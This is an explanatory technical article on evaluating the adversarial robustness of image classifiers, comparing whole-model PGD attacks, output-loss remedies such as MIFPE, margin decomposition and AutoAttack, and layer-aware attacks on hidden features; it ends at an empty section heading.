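# Whole-model and layer-aware attacks on robust image classifiers: why standard projected gradient descent can miss weaknesses

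## What is the difference between attacking a classifier as a whole and attacking its layers?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard case involves image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change can make a neural network misclassify an image, and that the same change can also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data. Researchers have since built many defended models, which are classifiers trained or modified in ways meant to resist such changes.

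Researchers can't tell whether a defence works just by inspecting it, so they attack the defended model and count how many of its answers stay correct. They usually use projected gradient descent (PGD) to try to raise the error at the network's final output. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) argued in *LAFEAT* that this overestimates the robustness of some defended models. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and an attacker can also target what the middle layers compute.

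### The rules of the attack

Take an image x whose correct class is y. The classifier f turns x into a list of scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. A fixed formula converts logits into probabilities: the probability of class j is pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

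L(f(x), y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and grows as that probability falls. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

The attacker's changes must be limited, since a large enough change would turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. A threat model states which changes are allowed. The most common one is the l-infinity limit, under which no number in the image may change by more than a fixed amount ε. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual limit there is 8 steps on that scale, written 8/255, and all 3,072 numbers may change at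 once. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this limit in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe it as the most common CIFAR setting in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any wider sense.

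The share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack is its robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is how fast the loss changes as that number increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest way to use them, which is to move every number once, by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

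PGD takes many smaller steps instead. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs

x₀ = Π(x + u)

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here u is random noise, each entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so that repeated runs begin at different places inside the limit. The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the gradient at the current image, and sign keeps only the direction of each slope: +1, −1 or 0. The step size is α. Every number with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the same amount, however shallow the slope, which is the steepest way up when the limit applies to each number separately. Π is the projection. It takes any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range for a pixel, and puts it back at the nearest permitted value. (The loss goes up although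 the name says "descent", because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

The same loop serves for defence. In adversarial training, the defender runs PGD on each training image and then trains the network on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ is the network's weights and δ the change to the image. PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 inside the limit of 8. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training, and kept 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Things have improved a good deal since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 defended models in RobustBench's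 CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best of them reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images.

Mądry and colleagues also had a reason to trust PGD as a test. They took five example images from each of two datasets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients. The second conjecture goes further than the evidence, because the experiment only tested how high PGD could push the cross-entropy loss at the output within the perturbation limit, and an attacker can use gradients to maximize a different function.

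### Two objectives for one network

We can split a network after any layer and write it as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h contains the layers up to the split and g contains the rest. The values h(x) are called hidden features, or latent features. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) write the network this way for every depth in turn in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*.

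A whole-model attack maximises some function of the final output, ℓ(f(x′), y), over the permitted images x′. Examples include PGD on the cross-entropy and PGD on a surrogate loss, which is another output loss chosen because its gradients are more useful.

A layer-aware attack maximises a function in which the hidden features appear in their own right, ℓ(f(x′), h(x′), y).

If two networks compute exactly the same function f through different intermediate steps, a whole-model attack behaves identically on both, apart from rounding error. A layer-aware attack generally behaves differently on each because it targets their hidden features, which are not the same.

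The layer-aware attack by Kumari and colleagues alternates between two steps. It first looks for a small change δ to the hidden features h(x) that makes g, the rest of the network, change its prediction. It then looks for a change μ to the image x that brings h(x + μ) as close as possible to h(x) + δ. LAFEAT instead freezes the defended model, trains a small auxiliary classifier on its hidden features, and attacks a weighted mix of that classifier's logits and the defended model's own. With all the weight on the defended model's logits, LAFEAT becomes a whole-model attack.

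*LAFEAT* has become the usual reference for attacking a classifier's layers. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) credits it with pioneering gradient-based attacks on latent features, but the attack of Kumari and colleagues is two years older and also works under an l-infinity limit with full access to the network. LAFEAT is more distinctive for having the attacker train a classifier.

Yu and colleagues call existing attacks and defences "model-holistic" because they treat the network as a single differentiable function from image to logits and tend to ignore the features in between. They conclude that model robustness "should no longer be viewed from a holistic perspective".

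### PGD is not a black-box attack

Although PGD is "holistic", it is a white-box attack, because it needs the network's weights to compute the gradient it follows. The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a black-box attack as one made with minimal or no knowledge of the system, perhaps only the ability to send it queries. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, and evaluators assume one to test a system against the worst case.

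That gradient also runs through every layer. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(f(x), y) = J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_h L(g(h), y).

The last factor gives the direction in which to change the hidden features so that the output loss rises. J_h(x) is the table of how much each hidden feature changes with each number in the image, and multiplying by its transpose converts that direction into a change to the pixels. PGD therefore changes the hidden features at every step, but it tries to maximise only the output loss, so scrambling the features doesn't contribute to its objective unless that loss also rises. A layer-aware attack keeps J_h(x) but replaces the last factor or adds a second direction to it. This can matter when the gradient that comes back through g is too weak or misleading to follow.

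Access to a model's weights makes an attack stronger even when it is a whole-model attack, which targets only the output. When Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD images on an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network, the original classified 64.2% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when they used its own gradients instead. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, combines three white-box attacks, which use the weights, with one black-box attack, which only queries the model. All four target the output. Someone who can only query a model can't target its layers, because they have no access to its hidden features.

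### What a perfect search on the output would find

An adversarial example is defined by the classifier's final answer and the size of the change to the input, not by h, and this limits what a layer-aware attack can add.

Define the margin of an image as the true class's logit minus the largest other logit,

m(x′) = z_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of zⱼ(x′).

Ignoring ties, the network misclassifies an image exactly when the margin is below zero. An adversarial example therefore exists within the limit exactly when the lowest margin within the limit is negative. Croce and Hein (2020) make the same point with the sign reversed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An attacker who could find that lowest margin for each image would know whether an adversarial example exists without looking inside the network. The images that layer-aware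 attacks produce must pass the same test at the output, so a whole-model attack could in principle find any that succeed.

With cross-entropy as the objective, an attack can miss an error even if its search is perfect. Suppose the network classifies one permitted image correctly, with probability 0.11 for the true class and about 0.099 for each of the nine others. The loss is 2.21. Suppose it misclassifies another, with 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for a single rival. The loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly may therefore choose the first image and conclude that the attack failed. With ten classes, only a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error. The problem is the choice of loss, and an attacker can fix it at the output by using the margin as the objective instead, after which every miss is a failure of search.

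However, no known method computes exact robust accuracy efficiently in general. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard under limits of this kind, even for single-layer networks. An attack explores only a tiny part of the space. If it finds an adversarial example, the network is certainly not robust on that image, but if it finds none, the image may be safe or the attack may have been too weak. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. All three figures are correct upper bounds, and 45.8% is the tightest.

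In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack produces. This error always makes the model look more robust than it is, so testing on more images does not average it out. The error can be very large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, scored 75% in its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10% with a stronger attack. Their attack also targeted the model's output, using the margin.

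Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. According to Croce and colleagues, these bounds often fall far below the true value, especially for models trained without certification, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds. In practice, an evaluator runs several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Adding an attack can lower the score or leave it unchanged, and the only drawback is the extra computing time.

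The advice in *LAFEAT* may well be right about how to search for attacks. Using hidden features might make wrong answers easier to find than following the output's gradient does, and how much easier depends on why PGD fails. But the advice is wrong as a definition of robustness, because a network whose answers never change within the perturbation limit is robust even if an attacker can scramble its hidden features.

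## Why does PGD fail to find adversarial examples that exist?

When PGD misses an adversarial example, the cause is either its loss or its search. Several of these faults are unrelated to hidden layers, and an attacker can fix them while still attacking the whole model. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

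### Confident networks and rounding

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ·∇ₓzᵢ.

The first term moves the image to lower the true class's logit. The remaining terms raise the other logits, each in proportion to its class's probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the weight on the true class is equal in size to the combined weight on the other classes.

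Rounding can destroy this balance when the network is very confident. Suppose there are ten classes, with a logit of 20 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Then 1 − p_y is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The computer therefore rounds p_y to exactly 1, and the true class's term becomes zero. The other classes' terms remain nonzero because each has a probability of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which the format can store because it is far more precise near 0 than near 1.

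The remaining gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose that raising one number in the image by one unit would raise the true class's logit by 3 and every other logit by 1. The exact slope of the loss is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ × (1 − 3), or about −3.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the attacker should lower that number. But the computed slope is +1.9 × 10⁻⁸. PGD keeps only the sign, so it takes a full step in the wrong direction.

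With larger logits, the whole gradient becomes zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) shows that this happens in 32-bit arithmetic once the largest logit exceeds the second-largest by more than about 103, because the other classes' probabilities then also round to zero. The threshold is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit. PGD then stops moving the image, and the measured robust accuracy is close to the network's ordinary accuracy.

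A defender can cause this without changing any of the network's predictions, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant preserves their order. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. Nearly every entry of the original network's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 before running the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu and Xu found that Δ on this network is mostly in the thousands. They measured a robust accuracy of 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy and 40.07% under PGD with the margin.

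### Rescaling the logits

Yu and Xu's remedy is a surrogate loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by Δ before computing the cross-entropy:

L_MIFPE(z, y) = L_CE(T·z/Δ, y), with T = 1.

The attacker recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. In the ten-class example, the logits become 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. This gives p_y = e/(e + 9), or about 0.23, so the true class's term returns to the gradient with a weight of −0.77 and the slope has the right sign again.

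LAFEAT attributed overestimates of robustness to attackers' neglect of hidden features. Two years later, two of the researchers behind it described floating-point error as "a fundamental reason" for the same overestimates and corrected the error at the output.

Vanishing probabilities can't be the whole explanation. Δ stays below about 10 on a network trained with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, and below 1 on one trained with another defence, hypersphere embedding. Both are far below the threshold of 103, yet replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE lowered robust accuracy from 55.21% to 53.22% on the first and from 61.43% to 53.85% on the second. Yu and Xu attribute the difference to small rounding errors, which occur even below the threshold. They calculate that the relative error in the gradient is smallest when the scaled gap is near 1 and grows as the gap approaches zero,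 which happens as an image nears the boundary between two classes. They also tracked images that MIFPE pushed over the boundary but cross-entropy did not, and found that under cross-entropy the margin fell almost to zero in the first few steps and then stayed positive.

Yu and Xu's own test of numerical precision counts against this explanation. They attacked the TRADES network in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and ordinary PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy each time. Moving from 32 to 64 bits shrinks rounding errors by a factor of several hundred million. If rounding errors had been keeping PGD from finding adversarial examples on this network, PGD should have found more of them at higher precision. Yu and Xu conclude only that extra precision is not a practical cure.

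The change in weighting may explain the gains better. Suppose an image is close to the boundary, with one rival class 0.1 below the true class's logit and eight others 0.5 below. Cross-entropy gives the nearest rival only 16% of the total weight on rivals, so most of each step goes into raising the other eight. After division by Δ, the nearest rival receives 87%. Far from the boundary, division has the opposite effect and spreads the weight over more classes. The attack therefore starts by raising many classes and concentrates on the nearest rival as it approaches the boundary, and it would do so even in exact arithmetic. Cross-entropy's weighting would also explain why some images stall just short of the boundary. *SDM* (2026), which proposes another gradient-based attack, calls such failures "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

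Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept the rounding explanation and derived a better value for T. They treat four cases separately: an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, and a targeted attack, which needs one chosen wrong answer, each before and after it has succeeded. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, they bound the relative error in the most important part of the gradient by

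ε_max / | c(1 − p₁)·∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁) |, where c = t/Δ.

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits, p₁ is the leading class's probability after scaling, and ε_max is 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic. Only c(1 − p₁) depends on the scale t. If t is too small, c is small, and if t is too large, 1 − p₁ is small. The bound is lowest at the value t* that satisfies

t = Δ·B(B − 1)/(−S), with B = Σⱼ exp(c(zⱼ − z₁)) and S = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z₁)·exp(c(zⱼ − z₁)).

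Both B and S depend on t, so this equation has to be solved for t. In the ten-class example it reduces to t = 1 + 9e⁻ᵗ, which gives t* ≈ 2.1 and an error bound about 30% lower than at T = 1. After an untargeted attack succeeds, a larger t always lowers the bound, so the method uses the largest t that doesn't make the true class's probability round to zero. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes t* at every step.

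Rescaling the logits is clearly worthwhile, but T-MIFPE's choice of scale adds little to MIFPE's. On one strong CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 67.96% with cross-entropy, 65.96% with MIFPE and 65.95% with T-MIFPE. AutoAttack reduced it to 65.87% after at least 4,900 steps. Across all the CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested under the l-infinity limit, the two rescaled losses differed by no more than about 0.2 points. T-MIFPE was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both networks for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. These tests used one random seed and only untargeted attacks.

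Rescaling also misses some weaknesses. On a network trained with MMA, a method that maximises the distance from each image to the nearest class boundary, T-MIFPE left 47.05% accuracy, compared with the 39.76% listed for AutoAttack.

### Imbalanced gradients

An accurate gradient can still lead PGD away from an adversarial example. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way this happens. An attack that uses the margin loss maximises z_max − z_y, where z_max is the largest logit among the wrong classes and z_y is the logit of the correct class. The gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises z_max and one that lowers z_y. If they point in opposite directions and one is much larger, PGD follows the larger one, even when following the smaller one would cause a misclassification.

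A one-dimensional case shows how. Let the image be a single number x that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. The true class is class 1, and the logits are

z₁ = 2 − 1.5·clip(x, −0.5, 0.5)

z₂ = 1 − x,

where clip replaces any value outside the range −0.5 to 0.5 with the nearer end of that range. The attack succeeds where z₂ − z₁ is positive.

| x | z₁ | z₂ | z₂ − z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
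| −2 | 2.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −1 | −2.25 |

At x = 0, moving right lowers z₁ with a slope of 1.5 and z₂ with a slope of 1, so z₂ − z₁ rises with a slope of 0.5. PGD therefore moves right until x = 0.5. Beyond that point z₁ stops falling while z₂ continues to fall, so PGD goes no further, and the network still gives the right answer. An attacker who ignores z₁ and only raises z₂ moves left to x = −2, where z₂ exceeds z₁ and the attack succeeds. PGD doesn't take this path because z₂ − z₁ falls at first.

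To measure the problem in real networks, Ma and colleagues define a gradient imbalance ratio. They take only those numbers in the image at which the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs, and divide them into those where the z_max part is larger and those where the −z_y part is larger. Within each group they add up the sizes of the combined slopes, which gives r₁ and r₂. The ratio is

GIR = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

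For example, suppose an image has three numbers, with slopes of −1, 2 and 1 for z_max and 3, −1.5 and 1 for −z_y. The third number doesn't count, because its slopes have the same sign. The first has a combined slope of 2 in favour of −z_y, and the second has 0.5 in favour of z_max, so the ratio is 4. A high ratio is a reason to doubt the test, but it doesn't measure robustness. In their study, the defence MART has a higher ratio than two defences that are much less robust.

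Ma and colleagues averaged the ratio over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for several networks and found much higher values for some defences than for ordinary adversarial training. They then ran 20 steps of PGD on each part of the margin separately. On the adversarially trained network, using only one part made the attack weaker, as one would expect. On the four most imbalanced defences, raising z_max alone worked better than using the whole margin.

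The margin decomposition attack applies this in two stages. In the standard 100-step version, the first 20 steps maximise either z_max or −z_y alone, alternating between restarts. The remaining 80 steps maximise the full margin, starting where the first stage ended. Each restart begins at a random point, and in each stage the step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and shrinks smoothly towards zero. In the one-dimensional case, a restart that begins by maximising z₂ goes to x = −2 and stays there during the second stage, because z₂ − z₁ falls in every permitted direction from that point. On one imbalanced defence, swapping the stages reduced the attack's success rate from 45.18% to 43.17% of images.

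Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing was a common cause. Ordinary training assigns all the target probability to the true class, while label smoothing divides some of it equally among the wrong classes. This pushes the wrong classes' logits towards a common value and flattens their gradients, so the −z_y part dominates. To test this, they trained networks of the same architecture without label smoothing and with a smoothing parameter of 0.5, then measured their robust accuracy under both attacks.

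| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raises an adversarially trained network's robustness by almost six points when measured with PGD, but not when measured with margin decomposition. The undefended network gives the clearest evidence, because PGD measures its robustness as 10.86% when it has none. Label smoothing also raised the gradient imbalance ratio under both ordinary and adversarial training, but more under ordinary training. Ma and colleagues think adversarial training partly counteracts the effect by pushing images towards particular wrong classes, which keeps those classes' logits from levelling out.

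The usual safeguards do not reveal the problem. Random restarts would quickly solve the one-dimensional case, where any start below −0.5 leads to the error, but they help much less in 3,072 dimensions. On a defence called adversarial interpolation, 40-step PGD left a robust accuracy of 72.48%. Using 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered it only to 70.70%, while margin decomposition left 45.07%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, made PGD slightly weaker, leaving 73.25%. The four most imbalanced defences also passed the standard checks for gradient masking. Single-step attacks and attacks without gradients did not beat PGD on them, and PGD always succeeded once the limit was removed. For each defence, Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and none caused an error.

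However, some of margin decomposition's advantage comes from its step size. Its steps start at 16/255 under the usual limit, while the PGD runs in the main comparison used a fixed step of 0.8/255, and Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps clearly improved their attack. The two faults are hard to separate even in the one-dimensional case. PGD with a step of 4, twice the limit, would jump from 0 to the edge at 2 and then to −2, where it succeeds without decomposing the margin.

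### A fixed step size

Standard PGD uses the same step size throughout. A large step can cross low-loss regions but overshoots narrow maxima, while a small step follows the loss upward accurately but gets stuck at the nearest local maximum. Croce and Hein also note that PGD does not adjust to the number of steps available or react when the loss stops rising. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps for all but the smallest step sizes, and the smallest did not give better final results. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps may therefore not be much stronger than one with 50.

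Signed steps of constant size can also return the image to a point it has already visited. If the attack has no further randomness, it will then repeat the same moves indefinitely. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behaviour to end runs early without weakening the attack. This can avoid much computation, since an accurate robustness estimate may require allowing thousands of steps.

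Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the common recipe of signed steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about a tenth of the limit was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They instead start with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that scales each step using the history of the gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They warn that these values also need tuning for each case.

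Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to work without tuning. Its step size starts at twice the perturbation limit, so that the attack can cross the whole permitted range. With a budget of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint. Each time it halves the step size, it returns to the best image found so far. It also uses a momentum term to smooth the path.

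In two sets of experiments, changing the loss strengthened PGD more than changing how it takes steps. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with tuned versions of standard PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best single setting of standard PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD lowered it to 49.46% with the margin loss, and to 48.53% with a rescaled version of the margin that Croce and Hein devised. Yu and Xu found the same pattern on the TRADES network. Adding both momentum and a shrinking step to cross-entropy PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 points, while switching from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered it by about two.

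### Following only the nearest rival

The margin loss compares the true class's score with that of whichever wrong class currently scores highest. PGD therefore moves the image toward that class alone, even if no perturbation within the limit can make the network predict it.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a three-class linear classifier and an image that is again a single number, x. As x rises, one wrong class's score gets closer to the true class's score but never exceeds it within the limit. As x falls, the other wrong class's score also gets closer, and it exceeds the true class's score at the lower end. PGD moves x in whichever direction increases the loss at its starting point. A random start leads to the wrong end half the time, so two restarts find the error 75% of the time. Their MultiTargeted attack gives each restart its own target class t and maximises z_t − z_y, so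 two restarts cover both wrong classes and always find the error.

If PGD targets a different wrong class on each restart, it provably finds an adversarial example whenever one exists for any linear classifier with C classes, as long as the permitted set is convex and there are at least C − 1 restarts. In a linear classifier, the difference z_t − z_y between the scores of a wrong class t and the true class y is linear in the input, so PGD reaches its maximum from any start. Ordinary PGD climbs the largest of these differences, which can have a separate peak for each wrong class, so it can stop at the wrong peak. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. Where only one wrong class was within reach, it succeeded on 92.39%. More robust classifiers tend to have fewer wrong classes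 within reach, so this problem gets worse as defences improve.

The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better, but the approach usually works well. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with three losses. The attack succeeded on 48.27% of images with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the margin to the nearest rival, and 51.36% with a separate margin for each rival. Some of the improvement comes from the extra computation used to run the attack once per rival.

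Targeting each class separately does not make up for a poor search. On the adversarial interpolation defence, Ma and colleagues found that PGD with small fixed steps and a separate run for every target class still left accuracy at 66.30%, while Auto-PGD with targets reduced it to 37.53%.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, combines several of these remedies with two attacks that work differently from PGD.

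Auto-PGD with cross-entropy avoids standard PGD's fixed step size but keeps the loss that most researchers use. It runs for 100 steps without restarts. Croce and Hein kept this loss untargeted, partly because it works best on defences with a random component, where an attacker gains from lowering the true class's probability as far as possible.

Another is Auto-PGD with a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on be the logits from largest to smallest. The basic form is

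DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator alike, so the loss does not change, and a defender cannot hide adversarial examples by inflating the logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the answer is correct, and becomes positive only when it is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form,

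DLR_t(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

and runs it for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. The denominator differs because the basic form would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was in third place. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models. Three of the largest gaps, of about 12 points each, were on defences that Ma and colleagues identified as imbalanced.

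Dividing by other logits can weaken the push to lower the true class's logit, or even reverse it. In the basic form, the weight on that logit is −(z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)², which is close to zero when the second and third classes are nearly tied. The attack then hardly lowers the true class's logit, and label smoothing encourages such ties. In the targeted form, the weight has the wrong sign for a low-ranking target. If the true class has a logit of 20, the target has 0, and the third and fourth classes average 10, the loss is −2. Raising the true class's logit to 21 increases the loss to about −1.91, although the target is now further behind. Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of scaling the logits and got the best results from the plain difference z_t − z_y, possibly for this reason.

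The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards that boundary. It uses gradients of the logits, so saturated probabilities do not affect it. It can leave the permitted range early and return later, which Ma and colleagues found also reduces gradient imbalance. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes as well.

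Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries. It is the only one of the four attacks that can still make progress when the gradients carry no useful information, for instance because a component in the network blocks them.

No single loss or attack is best on every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin to be the most reliable loss on average, but weaker than cross-entropy on some models. Switching between losses within a single PGD run helped further. Average robust accuracy fell by 1.05 points when cross-entropy was combined with the margin, and by 1.39 when it was combined with DLR. Croce and Hein measured how far each of AutoAttack's four attacks fell behind the best of the four on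 the same model. The targeted DLR attack fell behind by at most 12 points, FAB by up to 59, Square Attack by up to 70, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy by up to 89.

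## Are the hidden layers of a robust classifier weaker than the classifier as a whole?

The remedies for PGD's faults described so far all work at the output. The argument for looking inside the network began when Kumari and colleagues ran PGD directly on the hidden features of adversarially trained classifiers. They found that the later parts of those networks were easier to fool than the whole network. But an attacker can change only the image, and many changes to the hidden features don't correspond to any permitted image. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the classifier itself is weaker than PGD on the image suggests.

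### Running PGD from the middle of the network

Kumari and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They split each network at several depths i into its earlier layers hᵢ and its later layers gᵢ. To test gᵢ, they computed the hidden features hᵢ(x) of an unaltered image x and used PGD to perturb those features instead of the image's pixels.

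This needs a limit on how far the hidden features may move. A limit such as 8/255 means nothing there, because features in different layers have different scales. Kumari and colleagues therefore ran PGD on the test images and measured how much the resulting adversarial images x_adv shifted each layer's features:

εᵢ ∝ average over test images of ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x_adv)‖∞.

The expression inside the average is the largest change in any single feature. If adversarial images change the most affected feature by 0.4 on average, the hidden attack may change every feature by an amount proportional to 0.4.

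On every dataset, the sub-networks had lower robust accuracy than the whole network. Robustness generally fell as the split moved deeper and then recovered in the last few layers before the logits.

Part of this result follows from how the test sets its limit. If PGD on the image finds an adversarial example, the shift that example causes at layer i is a hidden change that makes gᵢ fail. If that shift lies within εᵢ, a perfect hidden attack must also succeed on the same image. With a limit large enough to include every such shift, gᵢ could never look more robust than the whole network, and it would look less robust if the limit included even one additional harmful change.

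The hidden attack can change features in ways that an adversarial image cannot. An adversarial image moves one feature by the maximum and usually moves the others by less, whereas the hidden attack may move all of them by the maximum, each in the most harmful direction. In a wide residual network of the usual size for CIFAR-10, the first group of layers outputs 163,840 numbers (160 channels of 32 by 32 values), while the image has only 3,072. Changing the image can therefore move these features along at most 3,072 independent directions at any point. After pooling, the last layer before the logits has only 640 features, which may be part of the reason robustness recovers there.

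### A steady network can have unsteady parts

Kumari and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to care about the sub-networks. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L_f for which

‖f(x + ν) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_f · ‖ν‖

holds for every input x and every change ν. It measures how much the function can magnify a change. When f consists of h followed by g, the constants satisfy

L_f ≤ L_g · L_h.

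If h at most doubles a change and g at most triples it, the whole network multiplies a change to the image by at most six. Making both parts less sensitive therefore lowers that limit.

Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that the converse need not hold. L_g measures g's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, but h may never move the features in that direction, so the product can be large while L_f is small.

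They estimated these constants near each test image by adding noise and measuring how much the output changed. Adversarial training lowered the constant for the whole network, but the constants for the sub-networks showed no such pattern. They took this as further evidence of vulnerability in the hidden layers. But the same result would be expected if training had taught h to keep the features away from directions in which g is sensitive. Random noise is unlikely to hit the most sensitive direction, so the estimates are probably below the true local constants.

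### Harmful changes that no image can produce

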